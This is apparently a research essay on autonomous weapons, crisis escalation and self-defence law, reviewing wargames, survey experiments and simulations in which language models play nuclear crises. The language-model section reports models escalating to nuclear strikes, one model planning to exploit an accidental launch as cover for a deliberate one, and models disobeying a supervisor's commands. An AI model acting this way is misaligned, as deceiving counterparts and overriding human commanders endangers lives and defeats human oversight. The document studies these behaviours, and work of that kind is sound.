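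Based on the game, crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. In Leys's Korean scenario, by contrast, South Korea loses confidence when robots replace US soldiers. The game does not refute Leys, because its players may have been easier to reassure than a real government with an enemy 50 kilometres from its capital.

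All of this comes from one game. Wong quotes Schelling's remark that even intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them, and a game is good at exposing such things. The planners of a naval blockade might never have considered that a rival could find it too small to understand. But one game cannot establish how often a crisis would take this course. Different US players might have ignored the destroyer or guessed its purpose correctly.

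Someone also has to decide how the machines in a wargame behave. In an Atlantic Council game about Chinese pressure on Taiwan, a control team of former officials, officers and a scholar judged the results of the players' moves. If people in that role expect autonomous weapons to act strangely, the weapons in their game probably will. Laird, who warned that fast weapons would push governments to strike early, co-wrote the RAND report, so that report's wargame and Laird's argument should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

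### Uncrewed fleets around the Spratly Islands

A later exercise tested whether safety rules could prevent clashes of this kind. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran it with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, had drafted possible rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, such as standard signals and limits on where armed ones may operate. The options ranged from a declaration by the United States alone to a detailed agreement with China.

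Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an attendee's account, describes a scenario set in 2030, in which China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, both sides deploy large numbers of autonomous systems, and war seems close. The participants included current and former US policymakers, senior officers, academics and specialists from AI companies. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution divided them into groups, which considered how the safety measures already in place might affect the course of the crisis.

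Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that they concluded the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refuses to, or agrees and then breaks them. Shugart argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its machines to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would also press China to moderate its own behaviour. If Chinese machines still acted unpredictably, US machines would at least not add to the confusion, which would make accidents less likely.

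The last argument is consistent with the arithmetic of counter-attacks, in which restraint by one side can be enough to make an exchange die out. The argument is weaker against a rival that attacks deliberately. Shugart's 2024 CNAS report, *Autonomy and International Stability*, accepts that either side might set the rules aside in a full crisis. Uncrewed systems give leaders a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step less serious than risking a crew, and leaders may not want rules that remove this option. The rules may therefore help mainly by making a crisis less likely.

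The exercise resembled an experiment, because groups considered the same crisis under different rules. But the verdict is the experts' judgement of what would happen, and counting how many groups went to war under each set of rules would have been a stricter test. The participants had also discussed Shugart's draft earlier in the workshop, which may have made them more sympathetic to it. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the project, thought the exercise exposed several weaknesses in the draft, so the participants were not there simply to approve it. One participant remarked that people had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. If so, the verdict came from well-informed people taking a first serious look at the problem.

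### Whether an automated threat is more convincing

RAND's wargame players used autonomy settings to show resolve. Commitment theory suggests this should work, because fear cannot stop a machine from carrying out a threat. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the idea with nuclear threats in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

The scenario is again set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack the Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In the first version that people read, Putin does not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. Half the people, chosen at random, read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected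 the missiles or aircraft. In both cases, British and US intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was also higher with automation, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent without it.

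Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that their wording had exaggerated the difference, because it told people outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, for a second study of about 1,060 people. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its extra effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. Part of the first result may therefore have come from how starkly the scenario described the machine's role. A real government would have to convey that role through speeches and intelligence leaks.

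The third study, in October 2024, put all three versions to 117 members of the UK Parliament.

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

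The MPs found the automated threat no more believable than Putin's own, but they were slightly less willing to defy it, by 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. On a yes-or-no measure, support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated.

Commitment theory does not easily explain these results. In the theory, automation makes a target back down by making the threat more believable, but the MPs backed down a little more without believing the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down against an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

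In the first study, automation raised the public's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and of a mistaken launch by about 13 points if it did not. Crossing the line therefore added roughly as much risk under the machine as under Putin, although this comparison is rough because it combines averages from two separate questions. Someone who cared only about that added risk would have had no extra reason to comply under the machine. The people who became more cautious were probably reacting to the overall danger, or to the thought of a computer launching nuclear weapons.

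Fear of a mistaken launch could also lead a rival to strike first, as in the earlier game of striking or holding. The survey asked only about helping Estonia, so it did not offer a first strike or sabotage as choices. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames by Schneider and colleagues (2023) in which many players who could hack a rival's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. That figure alone does not prove that the hacking made them more willing to attack, but it is a reason to doubt that a target can only comply or defy.

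Survey answers are good evidence of how a description affects a person's first judgement, but weaker evidence of what a government would do after ministers, officers and allies have debated the decision. The MPs' answers are more useful here than the public's, although most MPs would not make the decision either. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public nearly always responded in the same direction. They also note that other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and their own results differ on whether automation makes a threat more believable.

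These were also nuclear threats in support of an invasion. An automated machine gun is far less threatening, so the dread that may have influenced the MPs would probably be weaker. Everyone surveyed was also assured that the machine was switched on, which a real neighbour could not easily check.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The contrast suggests that governments care much less about losing a drone than about losing a crewed aircraft, but Russia may also have lost patience after a second incident in two months.

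Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, isolated the effect of aircraft type from such complications by running the same crisis with different aircraft, a method Lin-Greenberg calls an experimental wargame in an article for War on the Rocks. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each acting as a US planning staff. In the scenario, an invented country, Katunia, shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four randomly chosen teams and, for the other three, a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

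All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike. Two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could escalate the crisis. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. They joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams instead preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher alert level or a show of force.

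Even with only seven games, chance is a poor explanation for the result. If the type of aircraft lost made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes either way, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. The size of the effect is much less certain. None of the four teams that lost uncrewed aircraft recommended strikes, but the true rate among similar teams could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

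The games also could not separate the effect of attacking a crewed aircraft from the effect of killing its crew, because the crew died. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued. Deaths are therefore only part of the explanation, and officers seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

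Anger partly explained the difference. One colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But the teams mostly discussed practical matters, such as how to prevent another attack and whether the United States would look weak. The teams that lost a drone had the same concerns, and one of them planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones and threatened to use force next time. Restraint after a first loss can therefore make a second attack more dangerous. If Katunia had fired again, it might have hit a crewed fighter, and the United States would already have promised to retaliate.

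Randomisation makes this the strongest causal evidence in the section, but only about the choice the teams faced. Nobody played Katunia, so the games did not test how an opponent would have responded to the strikes. Players may also take more risks than they would with real lives at stake. Civilian leaders, who would have to approve an air strike, might weigh public opinion more heavily than officers do. All the drones were remotely piloted and unarmed, and their only provocation was flying near the border.

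### Whether machines make force more tempting

Leys suggested that leaders may send machines on patrols that they would avoid if pilots were at risk. Lin-Greenberg cites supporting studies in which US presidents, officials and members of the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's later book, Lin-Greenberg says that states are both more willing to use drones in a dispute and less likely to retaliate when they lose one.

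Rivals can exploit that restraint. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected no retaliation might be more likely to shoot down a drone. The Chinese players in RAND's game may have reasoned the same way when they attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft.

Whether machines make a crisis safer depends on whether the drop in retaliation per attack outweighs any rise in the number of attacks. Suppose that 60 per cent of attacks on crewed patrols lead to air strikes, but only 15 per cent of attacks on drones do. Replacing the crews with drones reduces the number of air strikes unless attacks on patrols become at least four times as common. These percentages are invented, and the experiments cannot supply real ones. Lin-Greenberg's games measured how people respond to an attack, but nobody can measure in a 30-minute game how many more patrols a government would order over several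 years.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in August 2023, uses a mathematical model to study whether autonomous weapons tempt states into war. Two major powers confront each other over a third country. Better autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, making war cheaper, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. The dissertation describes each effect as marginal and not guaranteed. This agrees with the earlier bargaining example, but a model works out the consequences of its assumptions, so the agreement adds little evidence about how real leaders behave.

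The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chances of winning and to make mobilising cheaper, because this would make its promise to defend the third country more credible. Making war less costly would, by itself, add less credibility.

The dissertation also found that moral arguments had the most influence on Russian public support for a military intervention, while robotic technology had no significant effect. This is evidence against the idea that people will back a war because robots would fight it, although the study could have missed a small effect. The US studies that Lin-Greenberg cites support that idea. The results may conflict because the two countries differ, or because people feel differently about AI-controlled weapons than about drones with human pilots. Public support also matters less to a leader who can start a war without it.

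### Crewed and uncrewed losses side by side

The findings conflict less than they first appear to, because they concern different moments in a crisis.

| What a government or its rival faces | Evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| It decides whether to send machines | US studies and RAND's model; no significant change in Russian public support | Readier to send them, though the evidence is mixed |
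| Its rival decides whether to attack a machine | A further wargame by Lin-Greenberg; Chinese moves in RAND's game | Readier to attack |
| It has lost a machine | No strikes in four games; milder answers from 158 officers | Milder response |
| It has lost a crew | Strikes in all three games; a missile attack in RAND's game | Harsher response |

A crisis can pass through all of these moments in a few days, as RAND's game did. The milder response to the loss of a machine kept that game below open war for several moves. It may also have encouraged China to keep testing its opponents, until those opponents sank a crewed submarine.

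For the border patrol, the most important distinction is between losing a machine and being attacked by one. If the neighbour destroys the patrol vehicle, the experiments suggest that the officer's government will probably take it calmly. But if the patrol kills a farmer, the neighbour has lost a person, and is unlikely to take much comfort from knowing that no soldier on the other side was in danger. Replacing soldiers with machines removes possible deaths only on the side that deploys them, while letting the machines fire more readily adds to the possible deaths on the other side.

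The neighbour might still be more forgiving if it believed that a machine had made a mistake, or less forgiving because a government had let a machine decide. None of these studies tested this, but Lin-Greenberg's design could be adapted to do so. Every team would learn that a foreign weapon had killed the same farmer. The researcher would randomly vary whether a soldier or a machine had fired, and whether the other government had announced the readier rules beforehand. Experienced people are willing to take part in such trials. CSIS ran its 2023 crisis games as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience and differed in how much they knew about a rival's use of AI.

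The main obstacle is finding enough participants. If 60 per cent of teams would retaliate after a soldier's mistake and 30 per cent after a machine's, a researcher would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With four players to a team, that is about 320 experienced people, more than eleven times as many as took part in Lin-Greenberg's games.

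## Simulated crises played by language models

A wargame with people takes months to organise, but researchers can run hundreds of simulated crises in hours if language models play every side. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text to generate new text. It can process the reports and news that the broad kind of trigger depends on, so an army could ask a model whether to put its border patrols at weapons free, or let the model's answer change the posture directly.

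In the near term, language models are more likely to advise military staff than to make decisions themselves. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude during the January raid on Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A natural answer would be to raise the readiness of the border units.

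The simulations test what a model chooses after reading a description of a crisis, not whether a camera can identify a truck or when a gun will fire.

### Two early studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose among 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, without showing the models the scores. They tested five models and ran each of three starting situations ten times.

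All five models escalated early on, even when the game began without a conflict, and in some runs escalation rose by more than half in a single day. In games with that neutral start, nuclear actions made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's choices, but the eight nations together took nearly 600 actions per game, so this came to an average of 1.2 per simulated fortnight. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. Rivera and colleagues had given the nations goals, some of which conflicted, and acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied how the models behave without conflicting goals.

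In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people in a game much closer to a posture switch. The first version of the study had 107 national security experts, and the current one has 214, in 48 teams. A US carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players recommend rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of what they recommended, and it misfires and causes casualties among the militia. The players then plan what to do next.

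Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon select targets automatically. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to use it fully automatically.

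The models also responded to a short list of presidential priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to use the weapon fully automatically, and it made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire. The models became more aggressive even though the list included avoiding escalation, perhaps because it ranked the other two aims higher.

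### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that did not have to match the announcement.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threats against cities. The tactical figure may slightly overstate actual use because it includes every move ranked at or above a limited strike, and two of those moves are threats. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

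Eight of the 30 options on the menu were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. This is less surprising given that the scoring usually awarded territory to the side that escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, the players read that allies would desert them if they backed down, and in another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

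GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one in six of its games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne suggests that safety training had made the model restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this restraint. The deadline games also had more frightening stories, and Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

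Payne's simulation also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that made it knew this was unintended. The models could have explained the accident publicly, but some planned to exploit it. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Officials who learn that their patrol has killed a farmer need an adviser that suggests telling the neighbouring state quickly, and these games give some reason to doubt that a model would.

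### Off-ramps until one side had to win

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a military crisis over a disputed border between two invented nuclear powers, Red and Blue. AI players on each side set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again found ways to de-escalate, this time without any demonstrations.

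In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation in such games may come from the objective rather than the model.

They ran each version only a few times, too few to establish this. If a model had a 30 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in any game, three games in a row would pass without nuclear use about a third of the time. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It had no assigned goals at first, and it had no menu of moves. The lack of a menu cannot easily explain why the outcome changed when Red got a new objective, since the players had no menu before that either, but it could explain part of the difference from Payne's games.

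### The model, its training text, the menu or the goal

The choice of model clearly makes some difference to escalation. Only one of Payne's 21 games stayed below the tactical level, a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. But later studies with GPT-5.2 show that a model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

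In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in a simple board game. Each model advises Alpha, whose leaders expect it to win. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version. With an English prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing, but never when the sides were level or Alpha was ahead.

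Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of many short scenarios, without a score or an opponent. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

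| Set-up | What the model was trying to do | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear strike level |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory over up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Gain territory before time ran out | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Win, with a launch guaranteeing victory | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action | Under 2% of answers |

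A long game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, but this can explain only part of the difference. A 2 per cent chance each turn would give only about a 20 per cent chance over 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. The rules and aims of the game probably explain much of the rest.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training text. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where they don't become training text. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024. They also found that a version of GPT-4 without safety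 training took nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, while the ordinary version took none. This is consistent with the idea that models learn to escalate from the text and that later training suppresses the tendency.

In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, but in only 37 per cent when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. But several other models launched almost every time, whichever language they reasoned in.

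Models are also trained on accounts of crises that ended peacefully. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model played a simplified Cuban missile crisis 60 times, and 93 per cent of the paths ended in de-escalation. The model may have repeated the historical ending. Similarly, in League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

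The evidence that a fixed menu of options distorts the models' choices is weaker. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the nuclear topics tested, the models proposed 40 alternatives, most of which combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Of the 40, 28 resembled the model's usual answer, eight were more restrained or cooperative, and four were more forceful. A menu therefore seems to distort single answers only a little. It could matter more over a whole crisis, because the way out is often a conditional offer, in which one side pulls back if the other does, and Payne's menu had no such option.

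### The objective as part of the posture

If the objective has this much influence, a commander should review it along with the other rules before a crisis. Suppose two brigades have the same firing rules and use the same model to advise on the posture of their border patrols. The first brigade tells the model to restore control of the disputed strip, and the second tells it to protect the post and prevent a wider clash. After the same burst of gunfire, the model may advise the first brigade to go to weapons free and the second to pull its patrol back. An officer who compared only the models and the firing rules would find no difference between the brigades.

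Elbaum and Panter show that a small change in wording can also reduce escalation. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation strategies before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

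Their result comes from one model and ten games per condition, and they did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims. A prompt is also a much weaker safeguard than a physical lock on the gun, because a commander who wanted a tougher posture could easily delete the added instruction, and models do not always obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

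Models also give inconsistent advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model controlled a trigger, the risk from this variation would accumulate. Suppose the software queries the model every hour about whether to switch to the counter-attack rules, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistaken yes each time. Over a week, the chance of at least one mistaken switch is about 82 per cent. Requiring several answers to agree would reduce random errors, but not errors caused by an objective that biases every answer in the same direction.

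### Separating the explanations

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. The players would either choose moves from a menu or write their own, and would either receive a goal or set their own, which gives four versions of the game. If nuclear use rose whenever the players had an assigned goal, with or without a menu, the goal would be the likely cause. If it rose only when they had both a menu and an assigned goal, neither would be enough alone to explain the rise.

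League and Dawson estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. A hundred runs of each version would give the rate of nuclear use to within about ten percentage points, precise enough to detect a difference as large as the one between their games and Payne's. More runs would not show whether the chosen model is unusual, so they also want to repeat the tests on other models. Newer models have already replaced most of those used in these studies.

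Researchers would have to vary the training text to test its effect on escalation. They could train one copy of a model further on accounts of negotiated endings to crises and another on writing about deterrence, then have both play the same simulated crisis.

The same design could test a posture switch directly. Each turn, the model would set a border force to weapons hold, tight or free, and some of the reported attacks would be false alarms. Researchers could then count how often the model loosened the rules after a false alarm under each objective, and whether it tightened them again after learning the report was wrong. Teams of officers could play the same scenarios for comparison, as the experts did in Lamparth and colleagues' game.

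## What the law of self-defence allows, and the safeguards proposed

A commander who moves the border patrol to its counter-attack rules also takes a legal risk, because the patrol may then be the first to use force. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The large legal literature on autonomous weapons mostly concerns conduct during a war, such as whether software can tell civilians from soldiers. By 2020, Leys had found only two papers that dealt seriously with how these weapons affect the law on starting a war. The position papers that the United States, Russia and China had submitted to the UN weapons talks did not cover it.

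The law of self-defence applies if the patrol fires into the neighbour's territory or at its forces. If the unlit vehicle belonged to a local farmer on undisputed home soil, domestic and human rights law would govern the shooting instead. On a disputed strip, each government would probably claim that the farmer was on its territory.

### Firing before any attack

The usual test for striking first comes from a quarrel over the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1842 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

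At 600 metres, the patrol can hardly meet this test. The vehicle has shown no weapon, and the patrol has other choices, such as backing away or warning the post to take cover. The officer has only 36 seconds to think, but the army created much of that pressure by setting the firing line where it did. A line at 300 metres would have doubled the time. A car bomb heading straight for an occupied post would come much closer to meeting the test.

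US rules of engagement are looser about timing than the law of self-defence, because they do not require an "imminent" threat to be immediate. A crew could therefore follow its orders and still leave its government with a weak legal claim.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike before it is attacked. Yoram Dinstein, whom Leys cites for the stricter view, reads the Charter as ruling out preventive force, but would let a state intercept an attack once the enemy has committed itself to it, apparently irrevocably. Thomas Franck argued that no law should oblige a state to wait for a first and perhaps decisive blow. The best-known precedent is Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian forces massing on its borders. The precedent is unclear because Israel at first said that Egypt had already begun to attack, which suggests it did not want to rely on anticipation alone.

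Leys adopts the Caroline test and describes it as the view of most experts and of US policymakers. The writers cited for this are largely American, so the majority may be smaller elsewhere. The dispute makes no difference in the case of the farmer's truck, since neither side would excuse the shot, but it matters for a hostile vehicle that has not yet begun its attack. The Caroline test might allow the patrol to fire on it, whereas Dinstein would first ask whether the driver could still turn back.

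Leys also draws support from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which left open their use in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. Leys argues that the same logic should apply to autonomous weapons because speed distinguishes both kinds of weapon from others. The analogy is weak because the court's exception concerned the survival of a state, which a truck approaching a border post does not threaten.

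### When the mistake was reasonable

A state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts behind its claim. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, which concerned US attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. The court also called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". A government therefore cannot win its case by showing that its officers sincerely believed they were under attack.

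In many countries, a householder who reasonably mistakes someone for a burglar and shoots them has a defence in criminal law, but states have little equivalent in international law. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that force in self-defence must be necessary to respond to an armed attack. If the supposed attacker was a farmer's truck, there was no attack to respond to. Leys relies on the legal scholar David Linnan, who found hardly any precedent or scholarship in favour of mistaken self-defence. The government would normally be responsible for the shot even if every sensor had worked and any human gunner would have made the same error. The court could have ruled on this point in the case over the Vincennes shooting, but the United States and Iran settled first.

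The test for self-defence may not be wholly objective. Some scholars think it leaves a state some discretion, even over whether an armed attack has occurred. Leys expects autonomous weapons to reduce that discretion. Investigators can ask a soldier whether she thought she saw a gun, misunderstood her orders or fired by accident. They cannot question software in the same way, so it is simpler to ask whether the threat was real.

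Leys makes an exception for people who act on a machine's advice, because investigators can still ask them why they trusted it. The same reasoning should apply to a posture switch. Even if the gun fired by itself, either a commander ordered the switch to rules that let the gun fire more readily, or a planner wrote the condition that triggered the switch, and that person could explain why.

### Killing people to protect a machine

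Force in self-defence must also be proportionate. On Dinstein's account, this means comparing the force each side used and the resulting casualties and damage. Suppose a scout car with three soldiers inside opens fire on an autonomous patrol while nobody from the patrol's own side is nearby. If the patrol shoots back, it may kill three people to save a machine. Leys thinks the law as people now understand it may require the patrol to hold its fire.

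Other authorities support the opposite view. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property alone can count as an armed attack. In Oil Platforms, the court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough. US rules of engagement also treat an attack on protected property as a hostile act. None of these establishes that a state may kill to save an uncrewed vehicle, and Leys does not claim to have settled the question. If the scout car is uncrewed too, returning fire endangers nobody and is much easier to justify, but the patrol would have to know that the car was empty.

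Heather Roff is stricter, arguing that a state that uses autonomous weapons defensively can never meet the proportionality requirement. Because machines cannot die, Roff expects the state to have less reason to stop fighting. Leys replies that Roff weighs every foreseeable harm of a wider war, while the legal test compares the response only with the attack.

The neighbour's right to respond to the patrol's shot with force is also in doubt. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands into another state, but not by supplying such bands with weapons. Leys asks whether a state that sends a machine has sent a fighter or merely a weapon. If it has sent only a weapon, the victims of a shot that no person ordered might have no right to respond with force. This stretches the judgment a long way, because the court was discussing weapons that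 a state gives to somebody else, and the border army operates its patrol itself.

In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ruled that local border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks under the UN Charter, even if people die. By the same reasoning, the state whose patrol killed the farmer would be responsible for the death, but the neighbour could not lawfully respond with force. Leys favours this rule because it would limit escalation. But a government would have to accept a killing without retaliating, and Christine Gray, a prominent critic of the ruling, thinks the commission overstepped its role.

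### Blaming the machine

A government that does not want a war may prefer to say that its weapon malfunctioned, and a rival that does not want one either may choose to believe it. Leys gives a real example in which the blame fell on a person instead of a machine. After Iran shot down a US drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump suggested that it was a mistake by someone "loose and stupid". The excuse came from the United States, the injured side, where Trump had to persuade the public that restraint was not weakness. A claim of malfunction will probably work best at preventing escalation when the injured side is already looking for a way to avoid it.

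The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed treating such claims as "war torts": a state whose autonomous weapon did unlawful harm would owe compensation but would not have to accept moral blame. The farmer's family would be paid, and both governments would have an outcome they could defend to their voters.

The excuse does more damage if a government uses it to deny all responsibility, claiming that what a hacked or faulty weapon did was not an act of the state, or that the manufacturer is to blame. Outsiders would struggle to disprove this, since armed forces have good reasons to hide how much authority they give their weapons. Leys does not endorse the argument but expects governments to find it attractive. If it worked for the first shot in a crisis, governments could also try it for atrocities committed during a war, for which lawyers generally consider commanders responsible.

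Malfunction is a poor explanation for an attack that results from a posture switch. The patrol that killed the farmer was following rules that a person had chosen. To be honest, a government would have to admit that its rules were bad. That is harder to say in public than that a computer failed, and the government could falsely claim a malfunction instead. If every government that attacks on purpose also claims a malfunction, the victim can't use the claim to judge whether an attack was deliberate.

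### Safeguards in the weapon and its orders

In 2020, Leys proposed making swarms absorb the first attack, keeping a low-bandwidth radio link that can tell a weapon whether a war is under way, adding a timer that returns the weapon to restrained rules, and preserving its data. Two further safeguards, human approval of posture changes and limits on time and area, follow from the failures in earlier cases and scenarios. The safeguards act on different steps between alarm and firing, so not all of them would have helped at 02:40.

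| Safeguard | Step it acts on | Would it have saved the farmer? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing the first blow | Treatment of the unknown contact | Yes, unless the software judged that people at the post were in danger |
| Human approval of any posture change | Trigger | Not if the commander ordered the switch |
| Time and area limits | New rule set | Only if the rules had expired or the road lay outside the area |
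| Automatic return to restrained rules | New rule set, once contact is lost | Only if the link had failed long enough before |
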